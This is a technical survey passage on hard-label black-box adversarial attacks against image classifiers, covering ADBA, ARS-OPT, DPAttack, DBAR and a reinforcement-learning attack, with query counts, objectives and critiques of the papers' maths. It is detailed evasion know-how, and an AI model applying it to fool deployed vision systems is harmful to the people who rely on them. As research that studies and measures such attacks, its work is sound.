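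Suppose the current best distance is 0.6, and two candidate directions have boundary distances of 0.45 and 0.25, which the attacker doesn't know. The attacker queries both at 0.6, and both labels are wrong. The attacker then queries both at 0.3, where the first label is correct and the second is wrong. The second candidate must have the smaller boundary distance, so it becomes the new best direction, with 0.3 as its recorded distance. This took four queries, whereas two binary searches would have taken about twenty. The attacker would have tried 0.45 next if both labels had been correct at 0.3, and would have kept the old direction if both had been correct at 0.6.

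A simple model also gives an expected count of four queries. Let $a$ be the chance that a candidate's boundary distance is below the tested length. If the two distances are independent draws from the same distribution, the test separates them with probability $2a(1-a)$. This probability reaches its maximum of one half at $a=\tfrac12$, so the best length to test is the median. Separating the pair then takes an average of two rounds of two queries each. The candidates aren't independent, since both are small changes to the same direction, but the measured averages were still close to four. ADBA, which tested the midpoint, averaged 4.3 to 4.8 queries, and a variant, ADBA-md, which tested an estimated median, averaged 3.4 to 3.9. The variant needed up to 18% more rounds because each one shortened the recorded distance by less, but it used fewer queries in total on all six networks.

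The drawback is that the distances ADBA stores are only loose upper bounds. The true distance of the new direction was 0.25, but the attack stored 0.3. The true distance of the old best direction may also have been less than its stored 0.6, in which case the attack could have replaced a good direction with a worse one. Wang and colleagues tried checking for this, but the check doubled the number of queries and improved the results very little.

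The main test of ADBA used 1,000 ImageNet images per network and allowed L∞ perturbations of up to 0.05 and 10,000 queries per image. On ResNet-50, RayS succeeded on 98.8% of images with an average of 1,244 queries and a median of 721, while ADBA-md succeeded on 99.3% with an average of 686 and a median of 273. OPT succeeded on 9.2% and Sign-OPT on 22.5%. Because ADBA and RayS use the same blocks and starting direction, the difference between them is good evidence that ADBA's method of comparing directions needs fewer queries. The much larger gap to Sign-OPT also reflects the restriction to signs and the coarse blocks, so it doesn't show that comparing two candidates is better than estimating a slope.

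### Momentum and better starting directions

*Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization*, from December 2025, returns to slopes. Its attack, ARS-OPT, keeps Sign-OPT's way of estimating them and changes how the search uses the estimates. Plain gradient descent takes each step from the current direction and forgets the earlier ones. ARS-OPT also keeps a second vector that accumulates past steps, in the manner of Nesterov's accelerated gradient method. In each round it does the following:

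1. It forms a lookahead direction, a weighted average of the current direction and the accumulated vector.
2. It estimates the slope of $g$ at the lookahead direction, using one-query signs to choose a combined vector $v$ and a finite difference of $g$ to measure the slope along $v$.
3. It updates the current direction with this estimate, and the accumulated vector with a larger multiple of it.

The multiple corrects for how little of the true gradient the estimate captures. With $q$ random perpendicular vectors in $n$ dimensions, the expected squared cosine of the angle between $v$ and the true gradient is

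$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{2}{\pi}(q-1)+1\right).$$

For $n=268{,}203$ and $q=200$ this is about 0.0005, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.022 and an angle of nearly 89 degrees between the estimated and true gradients. The search still makes progress because its repeated steps have a small component in the right direction.

The measured benefit of momentum depended on the target. The experiments used 1,000 ImageNet pictures and mean L2 sizes:

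| Attack and query budget | Sign-OPT | ARS-OPT | ARS-OPT, smaller space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4, untargeted, 10,000 | 8.79 | 9.30 | 3.92 |
| Inception-v4, targeted, 20,000 | 16.28 | 12.69 | 7.38 |
| Swin Transformer, untargeted, 10,000 | 9.90 | 7.21 | 3.99 |
| Swin Transformer, targeted, 20,000 | 19.95 | 6.96 | 3.79 |

Momentum helped greatly on the Swin Transformer, but on untargeted Inception-v4 ARS-OPT was behind Sign-OPT from 4,000 queries onwards. The attack in the last column draws its random vectors from a smaller space of 3 by 56 by 56 values. By the formula above, 200 vectors in that space give a cosine of about 0.12 with the part of the gradient that lies inside it, five times the earlier figure. Using the smaller space improved the results more than momentum did in three of the four rows. Another version, PARS-OPT, adds gradients from substitute models and reached 3.05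 on untargeted Inception-v4. An older attack, QEBA, reached 3.66 there without substitutes.

*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (January 2026) builds on RayS and ADBA. Its attack, DPAttack, starts from a better direction than the all-ones vector. It divides the image into small squares, separates each square into spatial frequencies, and measures how strongly each frequency varies across the image. It then draws random noise with the same mix of frequencies and keeps only the sign of each value. Computing this direction requires no queries. On ResNet-50, the resulting directions had an average boundary distance of 0.078 in L∞, compared with 0.363 for Gaussian noise and 0.518 for the RayS start.

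The new starting direction consists of runs of neighbouring entries with the same sign. DPAttack flips whole runs, or groups of runs, so that it doesn't cut through them as the fixed blocks of RayS would. With squares of 8 by 8 pixels there are about 11,000 runs, compared with about 150,000 individual values. It compares candidates much as ADBA does. The results on 200 ImageNet pictures against ResNet-50, again with an L∞ limit of 0.05, were:

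| Success rate within | 50 queries | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | 16.5% | 25.0% | 70.5% | 89.5% | 100% |
| ADBA | 22.5% | 49.5% | 87.5% | 93.5% | 100% |
| DPAttack | 55.0% | 66.0% | 92.0% | 97.5% | 100% |

DPAttack has a large advantage when queries are limited, but the advantage disappears as the query budget grows. It is also smaller on networks trained to resist attacks. On one such ImageNet network with 1,000 queries, the better of two DPAttack versions succeeded on 50.5% of images, compared with 45.0% for ADBA and 44.5% for RayS.

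Neither change produced the gain by itself. In a test on a vision transformer with 500 queries, ADBA's search succeeded on 75.5% of pictures whether it used the all-ones start or the new start. Flipping runs from the all-ones start also succeeded on 75.5%, while flipping runs from the new start succeeded on 85.5%.

The paper's theory links this kind of search to the fast gradient sign method. One theorem bounds how many random sign vectors an attacker must draw before one lines up with the gradient. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, an attacker would need about $1.5\times10^{13}$ draws for a 50% chance of reaching even a cosine of 0.1, taking the theorem's constant as 1. A second theorem shows that RayS's block search can recover much of the gradient's sign pattern if it picks nearly the best block at each level.

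A third comparison, with weaker support, concerns the number of queries needed to recover the whole sign pattern. It assumes that the gradient's signs form coherent blocks. For fixed blocks, the number of queries per gradient block is at least of the order of $\log_2(n/|B|)$, where $|B|$ is the gradient block's length. The paper measures this quantity at about 16 to 17. For runs, the number of queries is at most of the order of the number of runs that overlap the gradient block, which the paper measures at about 1. But the paper also finds that the strongest gradient entries in convolutional networks change sign almost every pixel. A one-pixel block always overlaps exactly one run, so the low count doesn't show that flipping the run would give each pixel in it the right sign.

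### Where the boundary distance jumps

Slope-based attacks rely on $g$ changing gradually with direction. The 2018 paper called $g$ "usually continuous" and illustrated this with three classifiers in two dimensions, but did not prove it. Later papers stated the claim more strongly. The Sign-OPT paper states that earlier work had shown $g$ to be usually smooth, and Wang and colleagues write that earlier papers proved the solution space continuous.

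The distance $g$ can jump even when the boundary is smooth. Suppose the wrong label applies inside a disc of radius 0.1 whose centre is 0.5 from the original picture, and again in a large region 1.0 away. Along a ray aimed at the disc's centre, $g$ is 0.4. As the ray turns away from the centre, $g$ rises to 0.49 at 11.5 degrees, where the ray touches the disc's edge. At a slightly larger angle, the ray misses the disc and $g$ jumps to about 1. The slope of $g$ also grows without limit just before the jump. The corners of a decision tree's rectangular regions produce the same effect.

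A second kind of jump comes from the limits on pixel values. In the two-pixel picture, $g$ rises to 0.85 at about 69 degrees and is infinite beyond that. An attacker can avoid some of these infinite values by clipping pixels at 0 and 1 and continuing, but the path is then no longer a straight ray.

Kinks, where $g$ stays continuous but its slope changes abruptly, are probably much more common than jumps. One occurs where the nearest wrong label switches from "bus" to "dog", because $g$ is the smaller of the two distances. Many networks are built from piecewise-linear functions, and their boundaries have kinks wherever two flat pieces meet. The function $g$ has no jumps if every ray crosses the boundary exactly once and at a nonzero angle, but nothing guarantees this for a trained network.

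The convergence results for slope-based attacks rule out most of these cases by assumption:

| Attack | What the theorem assumes about $g$ | What it then guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | gradient changes at a bounded rate | a nearly flat point within $O(n/\eta^2)$ steps |
| Sign-OPT | the same, and a bounded gradient | average slope of $O(\sqrt{n/T}+n/\sqrt{Q})$ |
| ARS-OPT (idealised) | smooth and convex | a gap to the best value of $O(1/T^2)$ |

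Here $\eta$ is the remaining slope, $T$ the number of steps and $Q$ the number of sign queries per step. Cheng and colleagues mention a weaker result for OPT, which takes $O(n^2/\eta^3)$ steps and allows the objective to have kinks but not jumps. Also, a direction where the objective is nearly flat may not be the best one.

The Sign-OPT bound is also limited because its second term doesn't shrink as the attack runs longer. For an input with 150,528 values and 200 queries per step, $n/\sqrt Q$ is more than 10,000, before multiplying by the unknown constant. Making this term small would take on the order of $n^2$ queries per step, but the attack works far better than the bound guarantees.

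ARS-OPT's $1/T^2$ rate, which is faster than the $O(\ln T/T)$ rate for Sign-OPT in the same analysis, depends on $g$ being convex, a strange assumption here. Multiplying $\theta$ by a positive number doesn't change its direction, so it doesn't change $g$ either. Suppose $g$ is 0.3 at $\theta_1$ and 0.6 at $\theta_2$. If $g$ were convex, it would have to keep rising at least as fast along the straight line past $\theta_2$, to at least 0.9 and then 1.2 after equal steps. But far out on the line, the direction approaches that of $\theta_2-\theta_1$, so a continuous, finite $g$ approaches a fixed value. A smooth $g$ can therefore be convex over the whole space of vectors only if it is the same in every direction, which would leave nothing to search for. The assumption could still make sense on a restricted set, such as vectors whose first entry is fixed, but applying the $1/T^2$ rate to the actual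 attack would need a further argument.

A jump harms some methods more than others. If one of OPT's probes straddles the edge of the disc, dividing the difference of 0.51 by 0.005 gives a slope of about 100, which can swamp the other 19 probes. In Sign-OPT, the same probe contributes only one of 200 equally weighted signs. RayS and ADBA only compare which of two distances is smaller, so the height of a jump does not affect them.

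## Success minus a weighted penalty on size

Searching over directions avoids the label-only penalty, whose flat terraces give a search nothing to follow. An attacker can also keep the penalty and average it over many random perturbations, which gives it a slope. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Universal Distributional Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attack with Reinforcement Learning*, state the goal of their attack, DBAR, in this way. The attacker chooses a policy, a probability distribution $p_\Theta$ over perturbations, where $\Theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers that define it. The best policy solves

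$$\min_{\Theta}\ \Big(\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p_\Theta}\big[\|\delta\|_\infty\big]-P_{\delta\sim p_\Theta}\big(s(\delta)=1\big)\Big).$$

The expectation is the average L∞ size of the perturbations the policy produces, and the probability is the share of them that change the label. (The printed equation omits the expectation sign, but the text describes the term as an expected norm.) Minimising the objective is the same as maximising success probability minus λ times expected size.

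The constant $\lambda$ determines how much success the attacker will give up for smaller perturbations. Suppose one policy succeeds 80% of the time with an average size of 0.03, and another succeeds 95% of the time with an average size of 0.05. With $\lambda=5$ they score 0.65 and 0.70, so the attacker prefers the second policy, despite its larger perturbations. With $\lambda=10$ they score 0.50 and 0.45, so the attacker prefers the first.

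λ is measured in success probability per unit of size. At $\lambda=10$, an extra 0.01 of size is worthwhile only if it raises the success probability by at least 10 percentage points. If pixel values ran from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, the same preference would need $\lambda=10/255$, or about 0.04. Changing the norm also changes what a given λ means.

For a single perturbation, this objective ranks attempts exactly as the label-only penalty $\rho+c\,(1-s)$ does, with $c=1/\lambda$:

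$$\lambda\rho-s=\lambda\Big(\rho+\tfrac{1}{\lambda}(1-s)\Big)-1 .$$

DBAR's objective is new only in averaging over a policy, which is a normal distribution with its own mean and standard deviation for each pixel value. Huang and colleagues describe the aim as a distribution centred as close as possible to the original picture, but the size term also penalises spread. A policy centred on a picture of 3,072 values, with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each, still has an expected L∞ size of nearly 0.04, because the largest of so many random changes is usually almost four standard deviations. The reward they train on has no λ because it divides success by size.

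### Why a success probability has a slope

In the one-pixel picture, the label flips when the pixel is brightened by 0.3, so brightening it by 0.20 or 0.21 leaves the label correct. If the attacker instead draws the change at random from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.1, 15.9% of draws exceed 0.3 when the mean is 0.20, and 18.4% do when the mean is 0.21. The success probability rises with the mean even though the label changes abruptly.

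To climb this slope, the attacker needs the derivative of an average with respect to $\Theta$, without differentiating $s$. Write $r(\delta)=s(\delta)-\lambda\rho(\delta)$ for the reward of one draw. The rule for differentiating a logarithm gives $\nabla_\Theta\, p_\Theta=p_\Theta\,\nabla_\Theta\log p_\Theta$, so

$$\begin{aligned}
\nabla_\Theta\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(\delta)\big]&=\nabla_\Theta\int r(\delta)\,p_\Theta(\delta)\,d\delta\\
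&=\int r(\delta)\,\nabla_\Theta\, p_\Theta(\delta)\,d\delta\\
&=\int r(\delta)\,p_\Theta(\delta)\,\nabla_\Theta\log p_\Theta(\delta)\,d\delta\\
&=\mathbb{E}\big[r(\delta)\,\nabla_\Theta\log p_\Theta(\delta)\big].
\end{aligned}$$

This is the log-derivative identity. The derivative now applies only to the policy, which the attacker wrote and can differentiate exactly. The reward appears as a plain number, and *Gradient Estimation and Variance Reduction in Stochastic and Deterministic Models* (2024) points out that it doesn't have to be continuous. The attacker draws some perturbations, sends one query for each, multiplies each reward by its $\nabla_\Theta\log p_\Theta(\delta)$, and averages the products.

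For a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the derivative of the log density with respect to the mean $\mu$ is $(\delta-\mu)/\sigma^2$. In the one-pixel picture with $\mu=0.2$ and no size penalty, about one draw in six succeeds. The successful draws average about 0.35, so each contributes about $0.15/0.01=15$ on average, while failures contribute nothing. The average over all draws is about 2.4, so moving the mean by 0.01 should raise the success rate by about 2.4 percentage points, close to the actual gain of 2.5.

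The second line of the derivation moves the derivative inside the integral, which isn't always valid. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) sets out the conditions, which normal distributions usually meet, and warns about distributions whose range depends on the parameter. Suppose the attacker brightens the pixel by an amount drawn uniformly between 0 and $\theta$. The success probability is then $1-0.3/\theta$ for $\theta$ above 0.3. At $\theta=0.5$ it is 40%, with a slope of $+1.2$. The identity gives a slope of $-0.8$, so an attacker who relied on it would shrink the range when widening it would raise the success probability.

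### What the averaging costs

The identity had been in use for attacks before DBAR. *AdvFlow* (2020) describes its role in natural evolution strategies (NES), a score-based method that adjusts a distribution of candidate pictures. *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks* applied reinforcement learning, which trains a policy from rewards, to a text classifier that returned only labels. That 2018 paper paid $+1$ when the classifier did the attacker's own task correctly and $-1$ when it did not. Its reward had no size term, which corresponds to $\lambda=0$. (Adding a size penalty to a reward of $\pm1$ instead of 1 or 0 would halve the penalty's relative weight, because the gap between success and failure is 2.)

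Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, measured how much worse a method of this kind performs without scores. Their label-only attack adds random noise to a picture many times and calculates a substitute score from the labels of the noisy copies. When only the top label is visible, this score reflects how often the copies get the target label. The attack then estimates the gradient of the substitute score with NES, within a shrinking L∞ limit instead of a size penalty. In targeted attacks on Inception v3 with a final limit of 0.05, the version with real scores succeeded on 99.2% of pictures with a median of 11,550 queries, while the label-only version succeeded on 90% with a median of 2.7 million. Averaging over noisy copies made the search possible, but it is also part of the reason the label-only version needed over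 200 times as many queries.

Estimates from the log-derivative identity are right on average but can vary greatly from one batch to the next. *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (2026) still lists this as a drawback. As an idealised example, suppose the boundary is flat, a picture has 3,072 values, the policy adds independent normal noise of equal spread to each, and half the draws succeed. A 100-query estimate of the slope of the success probability then points about 84 degrees away from the true direction of improvement (a cosine of about 0.10).

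Subtracting a constant, called a baseline, from every reward improves the estimate. The estimate stays right on average because the average of $\nabla_\Theta\log p_\Theta(\delta)$ is zero. With a baseline of one half, a success counts as $+0.5$ and a failure as $-0.5$, so failed draws also contribute. In the flat-boundary case, this raises the cosine to about 0.14, the same gain as doubling the number of queries. If only 1% of draws succeed, the cosine drops to about 0.05 even with a suitable baseline.

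The flat part of the label-only penalty can therefore reappear when the objective is estimated from samples. In the one-pixel picture, a policy centred on the original with standard deviation 0.1 succeeds in only 0.13% of draws, so a batch of 100 contains no success about 87% of the time. Such a batch leaves only the size term, which on average pulls the policy towards smaller changes. A wider policy would find successes sooner but would incur a larger size penalty.

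### When no perturbation scores best

The slope tells the attacker how to improve the weighted sum, but the best weighted sum may not be an attack at all. The following success curve is invented. Suppose that perturbations of size ρ succeed with probability

$$p(\rho)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-(\rho-0.04)/0.005\big)} .$$

The probability is 50% at a size of 0.04, about 12% at 0.03 and about 88% at 0.05. The attacker picks the size that maximises $p(\rho)-\lambda\rho$. At the best nonzero size, the slope of the curve equals λ:

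$$\frac{p(1-p)}{0.005}=\lambda .$$

For $\lambda=10$ this means $p(1-p)=0.05$, which has two solutions, $p=0.053$ and $p=0.947$. The objective has a minimum at the first and a maximum at the second, where the perturbation size is about 0.054 and the objective is $0.947-0.544=0.403$. An unchanged picture has no size penalty, so its objective is just its success probability on this curve, 0.0003. The attack is therefore worth making.

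| λ | Best size above zero | Success probability there | Objective there | Attacker's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.058 | 97% | 0.683 | 0.058 |
| 10 | 0.054 | 95% | 0.403 | 0.054 |
| 15 | 0.052 | 92% | 0.137 | 0.052 |
| 17 | 0.051 | 91% | 0.033 | 0.051 |
| 20 | 0.050 | 89% | −0.119 | no perturbation |

With $\lambda=20$, a perturbation that works almost nine times in ten has a negative score, and the best choice is to leave the image unchanged. This happens once $\lambda$ exceeds about 17.6, the highest ratio of success probability to size on this curve. With a fixed $\lambda$, the optimal policy can therefore be to make no perturbation, even when small ones would usually succeed.

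The table also shows that λ gives poor control over perturbation size. Raising it from 5 to 17 reduces the best size only from 0.058 to 0.051, and a slight further increase reduces it to zero. No value of λ makes any size between zero and 0.051 the best choice. An attacker limited to a size of 0.045 could succeed 73% of the time on this curve. A fixed-budget attack would find that option, but another size always scores higher under the weighted sum. A weighted sum can select only points where a straight line of slope λ touches the curve from above, and because the curve is S-shaped, no such line touches its lower and middle parts.

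This gap remains after averaging over a policy. A policy's objective is the average of its perturbations' objectives, so no policy can score higher than its best perturbation. If the attacker knew the model perfectly, the ideal policy would always produce the smallest successful perturbation, of size $\rho^*$, provided $\rho^*<1/\lambda$. This is the same threshold as for the label-only penalty, with $c=1/\lambda$.

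Suppose the smallest successful perturbations for three pictures have sizes 0.01, 0.04 and 0.06. With $\lambda=20$, these successes score 0.8, 0.2 and −0.2, so the ideal policy attacks the first two pictures and leaves the third unchanged. This is sensible if the attacker has no use for a perturbation larger than $1/20=0.05$. An attacker who wants the smallest success on every picture, however large, needs a $\lambda$ below $1/0.06$, or about 16.7, but doesn't know these sizes in advance.

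A suitable λ doesn't guarantee a good result either, because the result also depends on where the search starts. On the invented curve with $\lambda=10$, the objective falls as the size increases from zero to about 0.026, then rises. A search that follows the slope from a size of 0.02 therefore shrinks the perturbation to zero, although a size of 0.054 would score far higher. Conversely, with $\lambda=20$, a search that starts at 0.06 settles at 0.050, although a size of zero would score higher.

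The attacker can try several values of λ, as Carlini and Wagner did with the constant in their white-box attack, but each new value requires more queries. If the policy's perturbations shrink to almost nothing, nearly every query fails, and the attacker can't tell from the labels alone whether λ was too high or the image was hard to attack.

### A weighted reward for attackers who see scores

Domico, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Agents*, use a weighted sum in a reinforcement-learning attack called RL Min Norm. The attack proceeds in small steps. At each step the policy chooses three of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture and changes each by at most 0.01. An episode ends when the label is wrong or the steps run out. If $x_t$ is the picture after $t$ steps, the reward for the next step is

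$$R_t=c\,\big[f(x_t)-f(x_{t+1})\big]+\big[\|x_t-x_0\|_2-\|x_{t+1}-x_0\|_2\big].$$

Here $f$ is the correct class's lead over the next class, cut off at zero once the label is wrong. The reward is the decrease in the model's confidence, weighted by $c$, plus the decrease in the perturbation's L2 size. The second term is usually negative, because most steps move the picture further from the original. The attack needs the model's scores to compute $f$, so it isn't decision-based.

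The step rewards look like a different objective, but their sum is a weighted sum for the whole episode. Each intermediate picture appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so after $T$ steps only the ends remain:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}R_t=c\,\big[f(x_0)-f(x_T)\big]-\|x_T-x_0\|_2 .$$

Suppose $c=1$ and, over a three-step episode, the lead falls from 6 to 4, 1 and then 0 while the perturbation size grows from 0 to 0.10, 0.15 and then 0.20. The rewards are 1.90, 2.95 and 0.95, which add up to 5.80, or 6 minus 0.20. Every successful episode ends with $f(x_T)=0$, so its total reward is $c$ times the original lead, minus the final size.

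The cancellation is exact only without discounting. Domico and colleagues train with a discount factor of 0.99, which multiplies a reward 100 steps ahead by 0.37 and one 600 steps ahead by 0.002. The policy therefore gets a higher discounted return if the lead falls early and the perturbation grows late.

Discounting would be a serious problem if the attacker saw only labels. Replacing $f$ with $1-s$ would make the confidence term zero at every step before the label changed, so each step that enlarged the perturbation would bring only a penalty, and the whole benefit would come at the end. In one test, the trained policy's successful attacks took a median of 608 queries, and discounting would reduce a benefit that far away to almost nothing at the start. With scores, the policy is rewarded for each step that reduces the lead.

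In the March 2025 version of the paper, the constant $c$ multiplies the confidence term in both the reward and the rule for keeping a step. Domico and colleagues trained the attack against a ResNet-50 classifier for 5,000 episodes at each of a range of values of $c$ up to 100, and tested each policy on 100 images. Success and perturbation size both rose with $c$, as expected from the formula. The paper explains this result backwards, saying that a higher $c$ makes the agent give more weight to size. It also reports that at $c=1$ the trained policy's average distortion was 0.8 higher than a random policy's, which must be a misprint, because the trained policy's average is given elsewhere as 0.41.

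The revised version of November 2025 is inconsistent about where the constant $c$ goes. Equation 8, the rule for keeping a step, puts it on the size term, while equation 9, the reward, puts it on the confidence term. These placements have opposite effects, since a weight on size acts like λ and a weight on confidence acts like $1/\lambda$. In the revised sensitivity test, success and size both fell as $c$ rose from 0.001 to 0.01 and 0.1. That result fits a weight on size, and the text also describes the reward in that form. Anyone reproducing the attack should therefore check the code before copying a value of $c$.

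When $c$ multiplies the confidence term, a low value can make the attack fail, much as a high λ did on the invented curve. Changing three previously unchanged values by 0.01 each creates an L2 size of 0.017. If $c=0.01$, the first such step improves the objective only if it cuts the lead by more than 1.7. Later steps add less to the L2 size, because it grows with the square root of the number of changed values, and the hundredth step adds only 0.0009. The penalty added per step is therefore largest at the unchanged picture, where the attack begins.

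### A penalty compared with a limit

Domico and colleagues also built a version with a fixed limit, RL Max Loss, which rewards only the fall in confidence and keeps the L2 size of the perturbation at or below 0.5. During training, its average perturbation size stayed at about 0.37, while that of RL Min Norm with $c=1$ rose to 0.48 and varied widely. On images from the training set, the trained policies caused 75.0% to be misclassified with the limit and 86.6% with the penalty. The penalised attack also used larger perturbations, so its higher success rate doesn't show that a penalty is the better objective. The variation in its perturbation size does show that an attacker who penalises size can't be sure what size will result.

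Training with this reward accounted for only part of that success. A random, untrained policy reached 60.7% in RL Min Norm because the attack keeps a step only when the weighted sum improves. Under this rule, even random proposals make progress if the attacker can see scores. Training added about 26 percentage points and reduced the median number of queries from 961 to 608.

Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, limit perturbation size in their score-based attack by passing every proposed change through a function whose output can't exceed the L∞ budget, so the reward doesn't need a size term. They say a built-in limit isn't possible for L2 and suggest adding the norm as a penalty in future work. But RL Max Loss already enforces an L2 limit by shrinking any perturbation that exceeds it, so an attacker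 who knows the acceptable size can avoid choosing λ in L2 as well.

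## Success divided by size

Huang and colleagues state DBAR's goal as a weighted sum, but they train the attack on a ratio. For each query the attacker receives the reward

$$r(\delta)=\frac{2s(\delta)-1}{\rho(\delta)},\qquad \rho(\delta)=\|\delta\|_\infty .$$

A success earns $1/\rho$ and a failure earns $-1/\rho$. If a perturbation changes the label at an L∞ size of 0.05, the reward is 20, and at 0.04 it would be 25. If the perturbation fails, the reward is −20 at a size of 0.05 but only −10 at 0.10. A successful attacker therefore earns more by shrinking the perturbation, and an unsuccessful one loses less by enlarging it. Huang and colleagues intend both effects. (Their sentence explaining the formula misplaces a bracket, which would make a success worth zero. The displayed formula is the right one.)

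The ratio gives every success a positive reward and every failure a negative one. For single attempts, it therefore ranks all successes above all failures, and successes with smaller perturbations above those with larger ones, as the strict condition does. But the strict condition treats all failures as equal, while the ratio ranks failures with larger perturbations higher. The two also differ in practice, because DBAR adjusts a policy to raise the mean reward instead of keeping only its best attempt, and the mean can rise while the share of successes falls.

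*Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues, 2025) also divides by size, but its attacker sees scores. At each step, the agent adds noise to some patches of the picture and removes it from others. The reward for the step is the change in probability dilution divided by the change in L2 size. Probability dilution rises as the correct class loses probability to other classes. A step that raises dilution by 5 and size by 0.2 earns 25, while one that raises them by 8 and 0.5 earns 16. DBAR draws the whole perturbation at once, so it avoids the difficulty of rewarding individual steps using labels alone.

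### Training the policy

DBAR uses two neural networks of the same ResNet design, apart from their output layers. The actor defines the policy, and the critic predicts its reward. One iteration runs as follows:

1. The actor takes the picture and outputs the policy's mean and standard deviation for every pixel value.
2. The attacker draws a batch of perturbations, sends one query for each, and records the reward and the log-probability of each draw.
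3. The critic estimates $V(x)$, the reward to expect on picture $x$. The attacker subtracts this from each reward to get the advantage, $a=r-V(x)$.
4. The attacker updates the actor so that draws with a positive advantage become more likely and draws with a negative one less likely. The attacker also updates the critic to reduce its squared error.
5. The attacker repeats steps 3 and 4 several times on the recorded draws, in small groups, before drawing new ones.

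The update in step 4 uses the log-derivative identity, with the critic supplying the baseline. Suppose 80% of draws succeed and nearly all have size 0.05. The expected reward is $0.8\times20-0.2\times20=12$, so a success at that size has an advantage of 8 and a failure has an advantage of −32. A success at size 0.10 earns only 10, an advantage of −2, so the update makes that draw less likely even though it changed the label. If instead only 20% of draws succeed, the expected reward is −12, and a failure at size 0.10 earns −10, an advantage of $+2$. The policy therefore shifts toward larger perturbations when it mostly fails and smaller ones when it mostly succeeds.

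Step 5 saves queries because the attacker learns from each label several times. In the main experiments, Huang and colleagues made ten passes over each batch in groups of ten draws. In a separate test, more passes made training converge faster per iteration but take longer to run, and smaller groups made it less stable.

After the first update, however, the recorded draws no longer come from the current policy. DBAR corrects for this with a weight $w$, the probability density of a draw under the current policy divided by its density under the policy that produced it. The correction works only while the two policies stay close, so DBAR borrows a limit from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. Bakos, Madani and Davoudi (2024), in *Noise as a Double-Edged Sword*, give the standard form, in which each draw contributes

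$$\min\big(w\,a,\ \operatorname{clip}(w,\,1-\kappa,\,1+\kappa)\,a\big).$$

The clip function moves $w$ to the nearest end of the range if it lies outside. DBAR's version puts the advantage outside the minimum:

$$\min\big(w,\ \operatorname{clip}(w,\,1-\kappa,\,1+\kappa)\big)\,a .$$

The two forms are identical when the advantage is positive. With DBAR's $\kappa=0.02$, the update gains nothing from raising a good draw's probability above 1.02 times its previous value. The forms differ when the advantage is negative. The standard form stops reducing a bad draw's probability once $w$ falls below 0.98, whereas DBAR's form continues to reduce it. If other updates have accidentally raised a bad draw's probability above 1.02 times its previous value, the standard form lowers it again, but DBAR's form has zero slope there and does not correct it.

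The expression appears in both the paper's equation and its pseudocode, so it probably isn't a misprint. Huang and colleagues don't compare it with the standard form, so it is worth testing both when implementing DBAR. The difference may be small if the learning rate already keeps each update short.

A range of 2% is narrow compared with the 20% used by Bakos and colleagues, or the 10% that Domico and colleagues started with and reduced during training. Small shifts add up across 3,072 independent values, so moving every mean by a thousandth of its standard deviation typically changes the density of a draw by about 5%.

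Huang and colleagues built two versions of the attack with this loop. The context-free version trains new networks for each picture, so the critic has only one expected reward to track. The context-aware version handles many pictures. It picks one at random for each draw, so the actor has to learn which distribution suits which picture. Training this version takes many queries, but afterwards the attacker can pass a picture through the actor and sample a perturbation without querying the target model.

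Unlike in the multi-step attack by Domico and colleagues, discounting doesn't matter in either version, because a perturbation affects only its own reward, not the choice of the next picture.

### What replaces λ

Huang and colleagues present the ratio as a way to reach the goal in their weighted sum, $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\rho]-P(s=1)$, but no choice of λ makes the two objectives agree. For failures of size 0.01 and 0.05, the ratio gives −100 and −20, so the larger failure ranks higher. Under success minus λ times size, the smaller failure ranks higher for every positive λ.

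The ratio and the weighted sum can also rank policies differently when perturbation sizes vary. Suppose one policy alternates between successes of size 0.02 and 0.10, while another always succeeds at 0.04. Under the ratio, the first policy's rewards are 50 and 10, which average 30, while the second policy's reward is always 25. The first policy scores higher even though its average perturbation is 50% larger (0.06 against 0.04). Because both policies always succeed, the weighted sum is higher for the second policy for every positive λ.

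To see what trade-off the ratio makes between success and size, suppose every perturbation from a policy has the same size ρ and succeeds with probability $p(\rho)$. The mean reward is then

$$R(\rho)=\frac{p}{\rho}-\frac{1-p}{\rho}=\frac{2p-1}{\rho}.$$

At the best size the derivative is zero:

$$\frac{dR}{d\rho}=\frac{2p'\rho-(2p-1)}{\rho^2}=0
\quad\Longrightarrow\quad
p'=\frac{2p-1}{2\rho}.$$

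For the weighted sum, the corresponding condition was $p'=\lambda$. The expression on the right is likewise the gain in success per unit of size needed to justify a larger perturbation, but here it varies with both size and success. At 95% success and a size of 0.03 it is 15, so an extra 0.001 of size must add at least 1.5 percentage points of success. At 95% success and a size of 0.06, it is half that. At the same size with 60% success, it is only 1.7. It is zero at 50% success and negative below 50%, where the attacker gains by enlarging the perturbation even if the success rate stays the same.

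The invented success curve from the discussion of weighted sums, with 50% success at a size of 0.04, gives these mean rewards:

| Size | Success probability | Mean ratio reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2% | −99.5 |
| 0.03 | 12% | −25.4 |
| 0.04 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.05 | 88% | 15.2 |
| 0.0555 | 96% | 16.5 |
| 0.06 | 98% | 16.1 |
| 0.08 | 99.97% | 12.5 |

The best size is about 0.0555, where 96% of perturbations succeed. Leaving the picture unchanged is never the best choice, because the mean reward falls without limit as the size approaches zero. It was the best choice under the weighted sum with $\lambda=20$.

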